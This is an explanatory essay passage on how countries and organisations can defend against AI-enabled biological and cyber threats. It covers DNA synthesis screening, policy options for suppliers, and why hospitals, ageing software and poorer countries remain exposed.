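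The buffer for biology may therefore be partly used up. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement in a safety document that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. More dangerous capabilities, such as helping an expert design a new pathogen, might still have most of their buffer left.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the more promising defences, because many biological projects depend on buying it. A supplier can check who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles that of a dangerous organism. But screening has its own weakest-link problem, because even if suppliers with 95% of the market screen carefully, a determined attacker can look for one among the other 5%. Screening also costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less, and it will attract more suspicious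 customers as more of its competitors start screening.

Governments can reduce this problem without every country's agreement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, would have required federally funded scientists to buy DNA from suppliers that screened orders. That would have rewarded careful suppliers, but it couldn't bind private buyers or foreign suppliers that didn't want American research money. A law covering everyone who sells DNA in a large market would reach further. Suppliers could also warn each other about orders they had refused, which would make it harder for a customer to keep trying suppliers until one accepted.

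### Who is left exposed?

When each country suppresses the danger on its own, protection depends heavily on money and skill. A large bank can hire a security team and test its systems with the newest models. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to do the same. They consider programmes such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing to reach these organisations too.

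Old software makes the problem worse. PHP dates from the 1990s, and Palmer (2026), in *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift*, sees the October flaws as a sign of how much of the internet runs on ageing technology. An organisation with a ten-year-old version of a program may have to replace several connected systems before it can install a fix. Alpine Linux was still exposed after an upgrade, even though its developers understand software far better than most hospital administrators.

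Poorer countries have less money for defence, and a foreign government can cut off their access to the best closed models, as happened in June. Biological defences may also reach poorer countries late. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Fixing widely used free software is one of the cheapest ways to help all of these groups, because anyone can install the corrected version. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit that found one of the PHP flaws in 2024, but the flaw went unfixed for another two years, so donors need to pay for repairs as well as audits. Somebody must then install the repair on each machine, and attackers can use unpatched machines to reach others.

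Rich countries have less reason to pay for defences in poorer countries than they had to pay for smallpox eradication. Eradication let them stop routine smallpox vaccination at home, but if they help a poorer country secure its hospitals, they still have to secure their own, so most of the spending is aid. Disease surveillance is an exception, because stopping an outbreak early in a poor country can keep it from reaching a rich one.
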